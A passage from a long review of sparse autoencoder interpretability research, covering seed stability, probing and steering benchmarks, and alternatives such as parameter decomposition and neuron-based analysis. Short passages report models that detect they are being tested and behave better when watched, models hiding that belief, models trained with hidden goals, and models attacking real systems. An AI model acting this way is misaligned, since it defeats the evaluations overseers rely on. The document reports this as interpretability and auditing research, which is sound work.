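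Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their reconstruction errors. In a control with random Gaussian data, which has no sparse structure, doubling the dictionary size reduced the error by only about 3%. With GPT-2's activations, doubling it removed about 16% of the part of the error that width can reduce. These results support the idea that part of an activation is hard for any sparse dictionary to compress.

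The part of the activations that SAEs miss also affects what models do. Shi and colleagues report that removing SAE errors severely damaged one set of circuit explanations. In Anthropic's attribution graphs for an 18-layer model, 39% of the influence from input to output passed through error terms.

### Is there one right dictionary?

The early hopes for SAEs went beyond the premise that models store concepts as directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) observe that researchers who want to list every feature of a network seem to assume that it has one objective decomposition. They cite Lewis Smith's essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) on this point. A model could store many concepts as directions and still have no complete list of features. Examples of interpretable latents, however many, support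 only the claim about directions.

Leask and colleagues made the stronger claim testable. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (the units have no smaller parts).

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, to test whether they would learn the same latents. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, while SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

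The share of latents without a match fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the second SAE had a similarity of 0.10. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore miss interpretable latents that another run would have found.

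Wider dictionaries agreed less, as did TopK SAEs with more active latents, while longer training increased agreement. Paulo and Belrose concluded that absorption was not the main cause of the disagreement. Absorption grows during training, so if it were the main cause, longer training should have reduced agreement.

The newer designs reconstruct better than the older ones but seem somewhat less repeatable. On GPT-2, ordinary ReLU and gated SAEs, which both use an L1 penalty, shared more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Leask and colleagues found 94% agreement between two SAEs with 3,072 latents on the same model. That figure comes from much smaller dictionaries and a looser matching rule than the 30% on Llama, so comparing the two exaggerates the difference. Still, the direction of the difference agrees with Delisle and Tan's finding that the L1 penalty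 made important latents recur.

This would not have shown up in the usual scores. Braun and colleagues got similar results from two training seeds for every kind of SAE they tried, including the end-to-end kind whose latents differed greatly between runs.

### What the unstable latents do

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in 75% of them, but few latents were close to that average. Most reappeared in almost every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

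The unstable latents mattered less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Switching off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of stable latents. Counting shared latents therefore overstates how much of an SAE's explanation changes between runs, at least on GPT-2.

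Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the unstable latents from different runs cover the same region of activation space with different directions. A continuous circle would produce this effect, since rotating all its latents together leaves the error unchanged and each run could settle on a different rotation. Paulo and Belrose had suggested something similar. In GPT-2, though, the shared region has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, and even a random subspace of that size would contain roughly 60% of an average direction.

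To build a more repeatable SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed duplicates, kept the ones that recurred most and trained briefly. The result explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But repeatability can be misleading. Shi and colleagues describe a design that appeared stable because every run started from the same dictionary. When the runs started independently, the design's special constraint offered no advantage.

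### Missing latents and latents with parts

The stitching experiments by Leask and colleagues, described earlier, tested for completeness. On GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE counted as novel because each had a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in a 768-latent SAE.

One novel latent in the larger SAE responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher. Shi and colleagues report that adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by about 10%. Leask and colleagues then replaced the remaining latents with their closest counterparts in the larger SAE. By alternating these two steps, they moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288, and each step improved reconstruction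 on average.

The test for atomic latents raises a more serious objection to canonical features than the incompleteness of small dictionaries, which larger SAEs might fix. The meta-SAE, the second SAE that split "Einstein" into parts, used 2,304 latents to rebuild the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four of its own latents for each. The latent for rugby, for example, split into parts including sports activities, words starting with R, and Ireland. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

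The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that wide SAEs partly recombine what narrow ones learned. But the language model may not use the parts the meta-SAE finds. The meta-SAE is trained to find sparse combinations, and Leask and colleagues applied it to decoder directions without testing whether the parts affect the model's behaviour. They remained unsure whether canonical units exist.

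### When can sparse training identify the true directions?

Mathematicians can answer this only after specifying how the activations arise. As with the disentanglement theorem, the data alone do not determine the answer, so sparsity is needed as an extra constraint. But sparsity does not always favour the true features. As the coloured shapes showed, an SAE with spare latents can lower its penalty by giving a combination of features its own latent. When there are spare latents, the correct dictionary has the lowest penalty only if its features never appear together.

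Shi and colleagues summarise several recent theorems:

- Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that Group Bias Adaptation, the variant with target frequencies for groups of latents, recovers the true features if activations follow a particular statistical model.
- Cui and colleagues (2025) derived exact solutions for SAEs in certain settings and found that they match the true features only when those features are extremely sparse.
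- Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed the losses of SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders together. They showed that different dictionaries can satisfy the same objective, and they derived conditions that lead to absorption and dead latents.

Makelov and colleagues showed that a wrong dictionary can score better on the SAE training objective than the right one. Their example used data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with one true feature for each cloud. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary with two. An SAE that splits a feature may therefore be following its training objective correctly, even when the data have no finer structure.

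None of these theorems settles what happens in a language model, because nobody knows whether its activations meet their conditions.

### A record of the tests

Researchers began testing the format and recovery premises before most of the variants appeared. Few of these tests became a routine requirement for new designs, which researchers still compared mainly on fidelity and L0. The table lists the main tests by date.

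| Date | Premise | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Recovery | Cunningham and colleagues compared latents with random directions | Latents were easier to interpret, with little advantage in the last layer |
| May 2024 | Format | Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features | Circles for days, months and years |
| 2024 | Recovery | Makelov and colleagues looked for known features in a name-completion task | SAEs missed many repeated names that the model used |
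| 2024 | Recovery | Karvonen and colleagues looked for facts about board positions | SAEs beat a random-model control but fell well short of probes |
| 2024 | Recovery | Chanin and colleagues looked for first-letter features | Absorption in every SAE tested |
| January 2025 | Recovery | Paulo and Belrose changed the random seed | 30% of latents shared on Llama 3 8B, 42% on Pythia-160M |
| 2025 | Recovery | Heap and colleagues randomised the language model | Similar interpretability scores, but simpler latents |
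| 2025 | Recovery | Leask and colleagues compared dictionary sizes and split latents | Small dictionaries were incomplete, and many latents had parts |
| 2025 | Format | Engels and other co-authors studied SAE errors | A predictable leftover that may include a dense component |
| 2026 | Recovery | Korznikov and colleagues planted directions of varying frequency | SAEs found 7% to 43% of them |
| March 2026 | Format | Prieto and colleagues compressed correlated words | One-dimensional features also formed a circle |
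| May 2026 | Format | Feucht and colleagues traced calendar sums | The model added numbers, using circles with other periods |
| June 2026 | Recovery | Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 seeds | Most latents recurred, and the unstable ones mattered less |
| October 2026 | Format | Gupta and colleagues tested the gaps between weekdays | Seven separate states instead of a continuous ring |

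## Did better SAEs do better at practical tasks?

If latents are useful, they should help with some task that people can describe without mentioning SAEs. In early 2025, three groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on such tasks, mainly recognising a concept in a text and steering a model towards a concept. The simpler methods usually did better. Other researchers replied that the groups had chosen the wrong latents or the wrong tasks.

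### Probes on 113 data sets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a tweet is happy. Their ordinary probes used the whole activation at the last token of the text, while their SAE probes used only 16 or 128 latents, chosen as in SAEBench's sparse probing test. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

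Since an SAE discards part of the activation, they did not expect SAE probes to win when clean data was plentiful. They expected an advantage with poor data, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to go wrong. They therefore tested four harder conditions:

- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
- Class imbalance, with positive examples making up anything from 5% to 95% of the data.
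- Label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Shifted inputs, where the test texts differed in form from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

For the first two conditions, they tried five ordinary methods and kept the one with the best validation score. They then added SAE probes to the choice and measured how the test score changed. This design can show harm as well as benefit. If the best ordinary method scores 0.90 in validation and 0.91 in the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.89, the SAE probe is selected and the test score falls by 0.02.

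With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes did not improve the average score at any level of scarcity or imbalance. Validation data would have been misleading when labels were noisy or inputs had shifted, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard linear probe. Logistic regression did better on average in both conditions.

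One failure on shifted inputs involved a latent for the phrase "living room", which had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French ones because it did not activate on the French phrase. Removing latents that seemed irrelevant to the task raised the AUC by 0.02 and 0.05 on two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it.

### Gains that disappeared

Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes did slightly better on one data set about the misuse of biology. Its probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

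But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. The researchers therefore built one that could read the whole text:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here x_t is the activation at token t. Training sets q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and v, which determines how the probe scores that token's activation. With this probe available, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Anthropic's ordinary probe had also used the whole text, but it took the maximum of each activation entry across tokens. This works poorly, probably because single entries seldom mean anything by themselves.

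In a blog post, lead authors Subhash and Josh say this happened repeatedly throughout the project. They wanted SAEs to win and kept finding promising results, which vanished once they worked as hard on the baseline. Metric-learning researchers had earlier found the same problem when comparing new losses with old ones.

### Did newer designs make better probes?

The same study contains the most direct test of whether two years of new designs helped with a practical task. Kantamneni and colleagues took SAEs that the SAEBench team had trained on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents. These SAEs covered eight designs, from the original ReLU SAE of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024, including an updated ReLU recipe. For each design, the researchers trained probes on 16 latents, averaged the AUC over all tasks and kept the best result across L0 values.

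Later SAE designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between designs. Subhash and Josh call any improvement "marginal at best".

This result is stronger evidence against a large gain than against a small one. With eight designs, the correlation between date and score would have to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. SAEBench also used only one training run per setting, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

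L0 had a clearer effect. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, probes improved as L0 rose, while dictionary width made little difference. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used the largest available L0 throughout their main experiments. The result agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that most released SAEs have too few active latents. Inventors of new designs had mostly competed to do better at a given L0, but the choice of L0 mattered more for this task.

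### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar comparison on a single safety task, recognising when a user wants a chat model to do something harmful. They especially wanted to know whether probes would still work on unfamiliar prompts. They expected a probe based on a few latents to pick up the essential concept and ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

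The training prompts included harmful requests, many with jailbreaks, which are text added to get around a model's refusal. Some harmless prompts were made to look harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. The unfamiliar test set used different prompt collections, different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful. The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set 1,014 and the unfamiliar set 3,850.

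A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE latent could properly separate even the training prompts. Probes on several latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on real conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data, or resetting some latents before the extra training, made little further difference.

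Some of the gap came from information that the SAEs discarded. A linear probe trained on the original SAEs' reconstructions lost 0.002 of AUC on familiar test prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, and the extra training reduced the second loss only to 0.039. A conventional measure of reconstruction quality would not have shown that the discarded information mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

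Smith and colleagues also considered that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few features in the model. Even a perfect SAE would then do poorly on this test, and the result would count against the usefulness premise but not the recovery premise. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. This result and the other negative results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

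### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. A language model then wrote texts with and without each concept. To make detection harder, some test texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense.

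One of the simplest rivals, difference-in-means, needs no training beyond two averages:

$$w = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(x \mid \text{concept absent})$$

An activation that points along w suggests that the concept is present, and adding a multiple of w to the activation steers the model towards the concept. Steering with an SAE works the same way but uses a latent's decoder direction instead of w.

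For steering, a language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. For example, a response that mentions the concept in every sentence but ignores the instruction scores zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
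|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction per concept | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The detection score was low mostly because the latents were chosen by their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to choose the best latent for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but a classifier that only counted words did about as well. The latents chosen with labels scored slightly lower on steering than those chosen by description.

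Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain part of the result, since automatic descriptions tend to focus on single words and miss broader ideas. They tested only JumpReLU SAEs, so their figures do not show whether another design would have done better.

### Better latents or easier concepts?

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that people had been steering with the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to a pattern in the text, others mainly push the model towards particular words, and few do both. One early-layer latent fired on the word "primary". Amplifying it a little had no visible effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a late-layer latent that promoted "hair" led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

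To find latents of the second kind, they list the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction most promotes. They then amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral opening "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens in its next-token prediction. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, the output score is the change in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

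Removing latents with an output score below 0.1 raised the AxBench steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported for those layers. But their SAEs scored much higher than Wu and colleagues' even before filtering. The filter improved the scores by factors of 1.9 and 1.2, and the rest must come from other differences in procedure.

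The filter also removes concepts whose latents steer badly, while the other methods are still scored on all 500 concepts. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07 on both layers.

The benefit may not carry over to other models. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents a filter that uses descriptions of both what activates a latent and what the latent changes in the output. On Gemma 2 2B, over a range of cut-offs, this filter did 23% better than no filter and 31% better than the output score, which implies that filtering by output score did about 6% worse than not filtering.

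Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, whose title echoes AxBench's, argued that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They labelled a latent "baseball", for example, if it was active mostly in posts with that tag. They then applied a mild version of the output-score filter, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each.

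Steering with these latents came close to LoRA's AxBench score on several forums. Sampling latents at random and using the public descriptions instead gave roughly the low scores that Wu and colleagues had reported. Both results therefore seem sound for the latents they cover. Some latents steer well, but the public descriptions are a poor way to find them.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that had a well-matched latent. Prompting did better on their concepts than on AxBench's, possibly because theirs were simpler, so LoRA might have done better on them too. Prompting still beat the SAEs, and Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a "partial rebuttal". Their method also needs labelled data, and not needing it is one of the main attractions of SAEs.

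### Steering with five designs

None of these replies compared architectures. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared five (ReLU, gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU), using 90 SAEs across six values of L0 and three language models. They scored each SAE on automated interpretability and on AxBench-style steering.

The interpretability and steering scores were only weakly related, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.30. In a pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time. The relation was clearest at an L0 (number of active latents) of about 50 and disappeared at high L0. Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found that steering worked about equally well at low and high L0.

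Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed how confident the model was about its next token when amplified.

| Model | Average steering score, all latents | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.289 |

Choosing among the latents of a finished SAE helped every design on every model and at least doubled the average score. BatchTopK had the most stable gains. The averages before selection are close to AxBench's 0.165, which suggests that the poor AxBench result was not specific to JumpReLU. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers divided the latents into groups and kept the group that steered best for each SAE.

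They also report that, after selection, interpretability no longer predicted success. However, they correlated interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain, and an SAE that steers well from the start has less room to gain. The result therefore does not show that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the selected latents steer.

### Acting on known concepts and finding unknown ones

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept most of the negative results but think they concern the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, the researcher names the concept at the start. Many methods can then be used, including prompting, which works well because language models are already trained to follow prompts. They expect SAEs to be more useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept. For example, a researcher may want to know what makes people click on a headline.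 The answer might be a familiar idea, such as surprise, that the researcher could not have named in advance.

The distinction fits much of the evidence, but some tasks with known concepts are exceptions. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an experiment in which, when labelled data was scarce, switching off SAE latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such positive results are increasing.

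A strong baseline is a harder test of SAEs' advantage in discovery. Debugging a data set is a form of discovery, because nobody knows beforehand what is wrong with it. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded without detecting harm. They doubted they would have found this with linear probes alone. Fixing the problem probably also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAEs, so the headline comparison probably understates what SAEs contributed.

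Kantamneni and colleagues found two more such problems. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, a latent for punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. In a well-known test of grammar, a latent for ungrammatical sentences often didn't match the official labels, and many of the mismatched labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this one latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

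But they could also find both problems without an SAE. They ran the logistic regression probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. The grammar probe also picked out mislabelled sentences. On these two data sets, the SAE was mainly a more convenient way to discover the problems, since public tools already described its latents. It could have a greater advantage elsewhere, because a probe's single direction may mix several patterns, while an SAE lists many candidates separately. Subhash and Josh expect their baseline to fail when the misleading pattern is only the second or third most important.

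Researchers can use this list to generate hypotheses. Rajiv Movva and colleagues trained SAEs on news headlines and on speeches in the US Congress, then looked for latents that predicted clicks or the speaker's party. These included a latent for headlines about protest and another for speeches that criticised Congress for inaction. Researchers can test whether such a latent also predicts clicks or party in new headlines or speeches, so the hypothesis can be valuable even if the latent matches no feature of the language model. The usefulness premise could therefore be true here without the recovery premise being true.

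The argument for this use does not depend on any particular SAE variant. Peng and colleagues describe TopK as a common choice, count transcoders as SAEs, and expect the best architecture to change.

Auditing a model for a hidden objective is also a discovery task, since the auditor does not know what the objective is. Smith and colleagues list auditing among the "signs of life" for SAEs, but only as a potential use.

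The type of dictionary matters more for attribution graphs, which Anthropic used to study questions such as what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Anthropic built the graphs with cross-layer transcoders, which are designed to make the effects of latents on one another easier to trace. The gated, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka variants were not designed for this. An explanation of a model's computation also has to rely on concepts the model really uses, not just useful ones, so the large share of influence that passes through error terms in Anthropic's graphs is a more serious problem than it would be for someone studying headlines.

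## How did the field respond to the negative results?

When Smith and colleagues published their harmful-intent results in March 2025, they also announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would do less fundamental research on SAEs. They did not think their experiment alone justified this, but other groups had found similar results on probing, steering and unlearning, and most of the clear wins for SAEs involved simple concepts or contrived settings. If SAEs were a big step forward, they argued, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. They suspected that the field, hoping SAEs would transform interpretability, had invested too much in them.

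The team kept SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour. It planned next to compare versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

Smith and colleagues still wanted some SAE research, but with much less effort spent on improving the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. They favored projects that would find the cause of a known defect and check that a proposed fix reduced it, and they saw Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. Google DeepMind continued to work on SAEs after giving them lower priority, and nine months later it released Gemma Scope 2, which used Matryoshka training throughout.

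### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same reasoning to the whole field. They asked researchers to measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models where success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. They also recommended trying the simplest methods first and inventing new ones only when those fail.

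SAEs are the team's main example of what goes wrong without practical tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thought it had made "significant tactical errors". Its new architectures recovered more of the loss at a given L0, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or what researchers could do with a lower error. The team learned far more from practical tasks.

One such task came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, largely because it detected that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this detection from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not provide a better one.

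Proxy tasks can also measure understanding. In one study that Google DeepMind cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. SAEs were useful in that search, which fits Peng and colleagues' view that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. The proposal allows curiosity-driven work, but the team aims to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that could confirm its findings. The problem of the moon's perigee, an example from Kuhn, took sixty years to resolve and would have failed that two-week test. But astronomers could check each attempt against the moon's observed motion, and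 SAE researchers had no comparable check.

### Anthropic turns to near-term safety

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar but more gradual change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the year before the announcement on 3 December 2026, it moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

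Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to any failure of SAEs. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less. Models had also attacked real computer systems, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" during the attacks.

Translating activations into text was proving more tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that resembles an SAE but uses a written description instead of a list of latents. One copy of the language model turns an activation into text, and a second copy turns the text back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains both copies together to make the reconstructed activation match the original. Subhash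 Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, had also led the study of SAE probes on 113 data sets.

This method does not need the format premise, because text can describe a feature whether or not the feature is a single direction. However, it has its own version of the recovery problem, because training rewards a description for helping the second copy reconstruct the activation, not directly for being true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post critical of the pragmatic approach, warns that such a system can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to monitor.

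There is some evidence that the descriptions are useful. They became more informative during training on three Claude models. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

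### Parameter decomposition

Neither laboratory had replaced the theory behind SAEs with a new one. The most developed candidate is parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights instead of its activations. Sharkey designed it mainly to resolve the anomalies in SAE research. It also defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism in the network.

In the version by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the first step is to write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

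$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad Wx \approx \sum_c u_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$$

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the input x with v_c and multiplies u_c by the result. Suppose one subcomponent has v = (1, 0) and u = (2, 0), and another has v = (0, 1) and u = (0, 3). For the input (1, 0), the output is (2, 0) with or without the second subcomponent. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

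Training then pursues four goals:

- The pieces add up to the original weights. An extra term holds any remaining difference.
- As few pieces as possible matter on any one input.
- The network gives the same output when any combination of the other pieces is wholly or partly removed.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

For the second and third goals, the method trains a function to estimate how much each piece matters on a given input. It weakens or removes pieces that seem unnecessary and penalises any resulting change in the network's output.

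The phrase "any combination" is meant to prevent feature splitting. Suppose the decomposition contained two copies of one mechanism, one for female names and one for male names. On a female name, the male-name copy should be unnecessary, so the output should be the same with or without it. But if both copies do the same thing, adding the male-name copy doubles the effect, so the split fails the test.

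Testing every combination of removals is impossible, so it matters which ones are tested. Suppose 50 unnecessary pieces each add 1 to an output and 50 others each subtract 1, so that together they cancel. Removing a random fraction of each piece typically changes the output by about 3, but removing only the 50 that subtract changes it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use an adversary that searches for the most damaging removals, which random sampling would almost never find.

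This was the third version of parameter decomposition in 15 months. The first, introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), used components that were each as large as the whole network, so 100 components would take up 100 times as much memory as the network. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), this first version picked the active components with a batch top-k rule, much as BatchTopK SAEs pick latents. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used smaller components, which took up less memory, and tested them by removing them at random.

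Bushnaq and colleagues applied their version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about the size of the Pythia-70M model that Cunningham and colleagues had used in 2023. They report that it trades off sparsity and reconstruction better than transcoders do, with less feature splitting and similar interpretability. They also found pieces of attention layers that spanned several heads, and edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicted emotions.

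These results have some of the same weaknesses as the early evidence for SAE variants. The inventors ran the comparisons themselves, used one small model, and relied partly on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. But surviving adversarial removal is a stricter requirement than any in ordinary SAE training. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that it is a philosophical question whether networks outside toy examples have "ground truth" mechanisms.

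*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) extends the approach to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times as large. It argues that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways and that the weights alone do not show which decomposition the model uses, so it decomposes the activations as well. At this larger scale, parameter decomposition has become less of an alternative to activation features, which supports Adam Shai's suspicion that the two approaches were not so different.

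### A return to neurons

More radically, some researchers think that neurons were interpretable all along. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, including a circuit that Cammarata helped discover in 2019. In the image model containing that circuit, most of the confusion came from flaws in the architecture and weak tools for studying neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

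Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. The figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata regards these as natural extensions of one job, but a stricter rater might count them as several. Cammarata presents the essay's thesis as a working hypothesis.

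*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neurons would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject.

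Neurons also did reasonably well on practical tasks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods. Because neurons need no extra training, an SAE would have to do clearly better to be worth training.

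Not everyone accepts this view. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still assume that models use superposition and that neurons are polysemantic. By late 2026, therefore, researchers disagreed about whether the problem SAEs were meant to solve was real.

### The case for continuing

*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the loss of interest in SAEs an overcorrection. The author concedes that SAEs had not helped in their own research and explain only about 80% of the variance in activations. The author still considers them the best attempt so far to find the concepts a language model uses.

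The author thinks an incomplete dictionary can still help to explain a behaviour if researchers keep the SAE's error as a separate term. If the error turns out to matter, they know that the SAE has missed something relevant. This is a sensible safeguard, although much of the influence in Anthropic's attribution graphs passed through error terms. The author also attributes the similar scores of trained and randomised language models to poor automated descriptions, which should improve as AI does. Proposed improvements to SAEs include using earlier tokens to choose latents and training that choice with reinforcement learning.

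Better measurement is another reason for hope. A less noisy benchmark would let small gains add up, but it would not guarantee that such gains exist or that they would help with practical tasks.

New variants kept appearing, including AdaptiveK and the other 2026 designs described earlier. Anthropic's June 2026 research update includes turn-averaged SAEs, from researchers on its fellowship programme. In November, *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) described replacing every attention and feed-forward block of GPT-2 with transcoders of three designs.

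### Why variants were attractive

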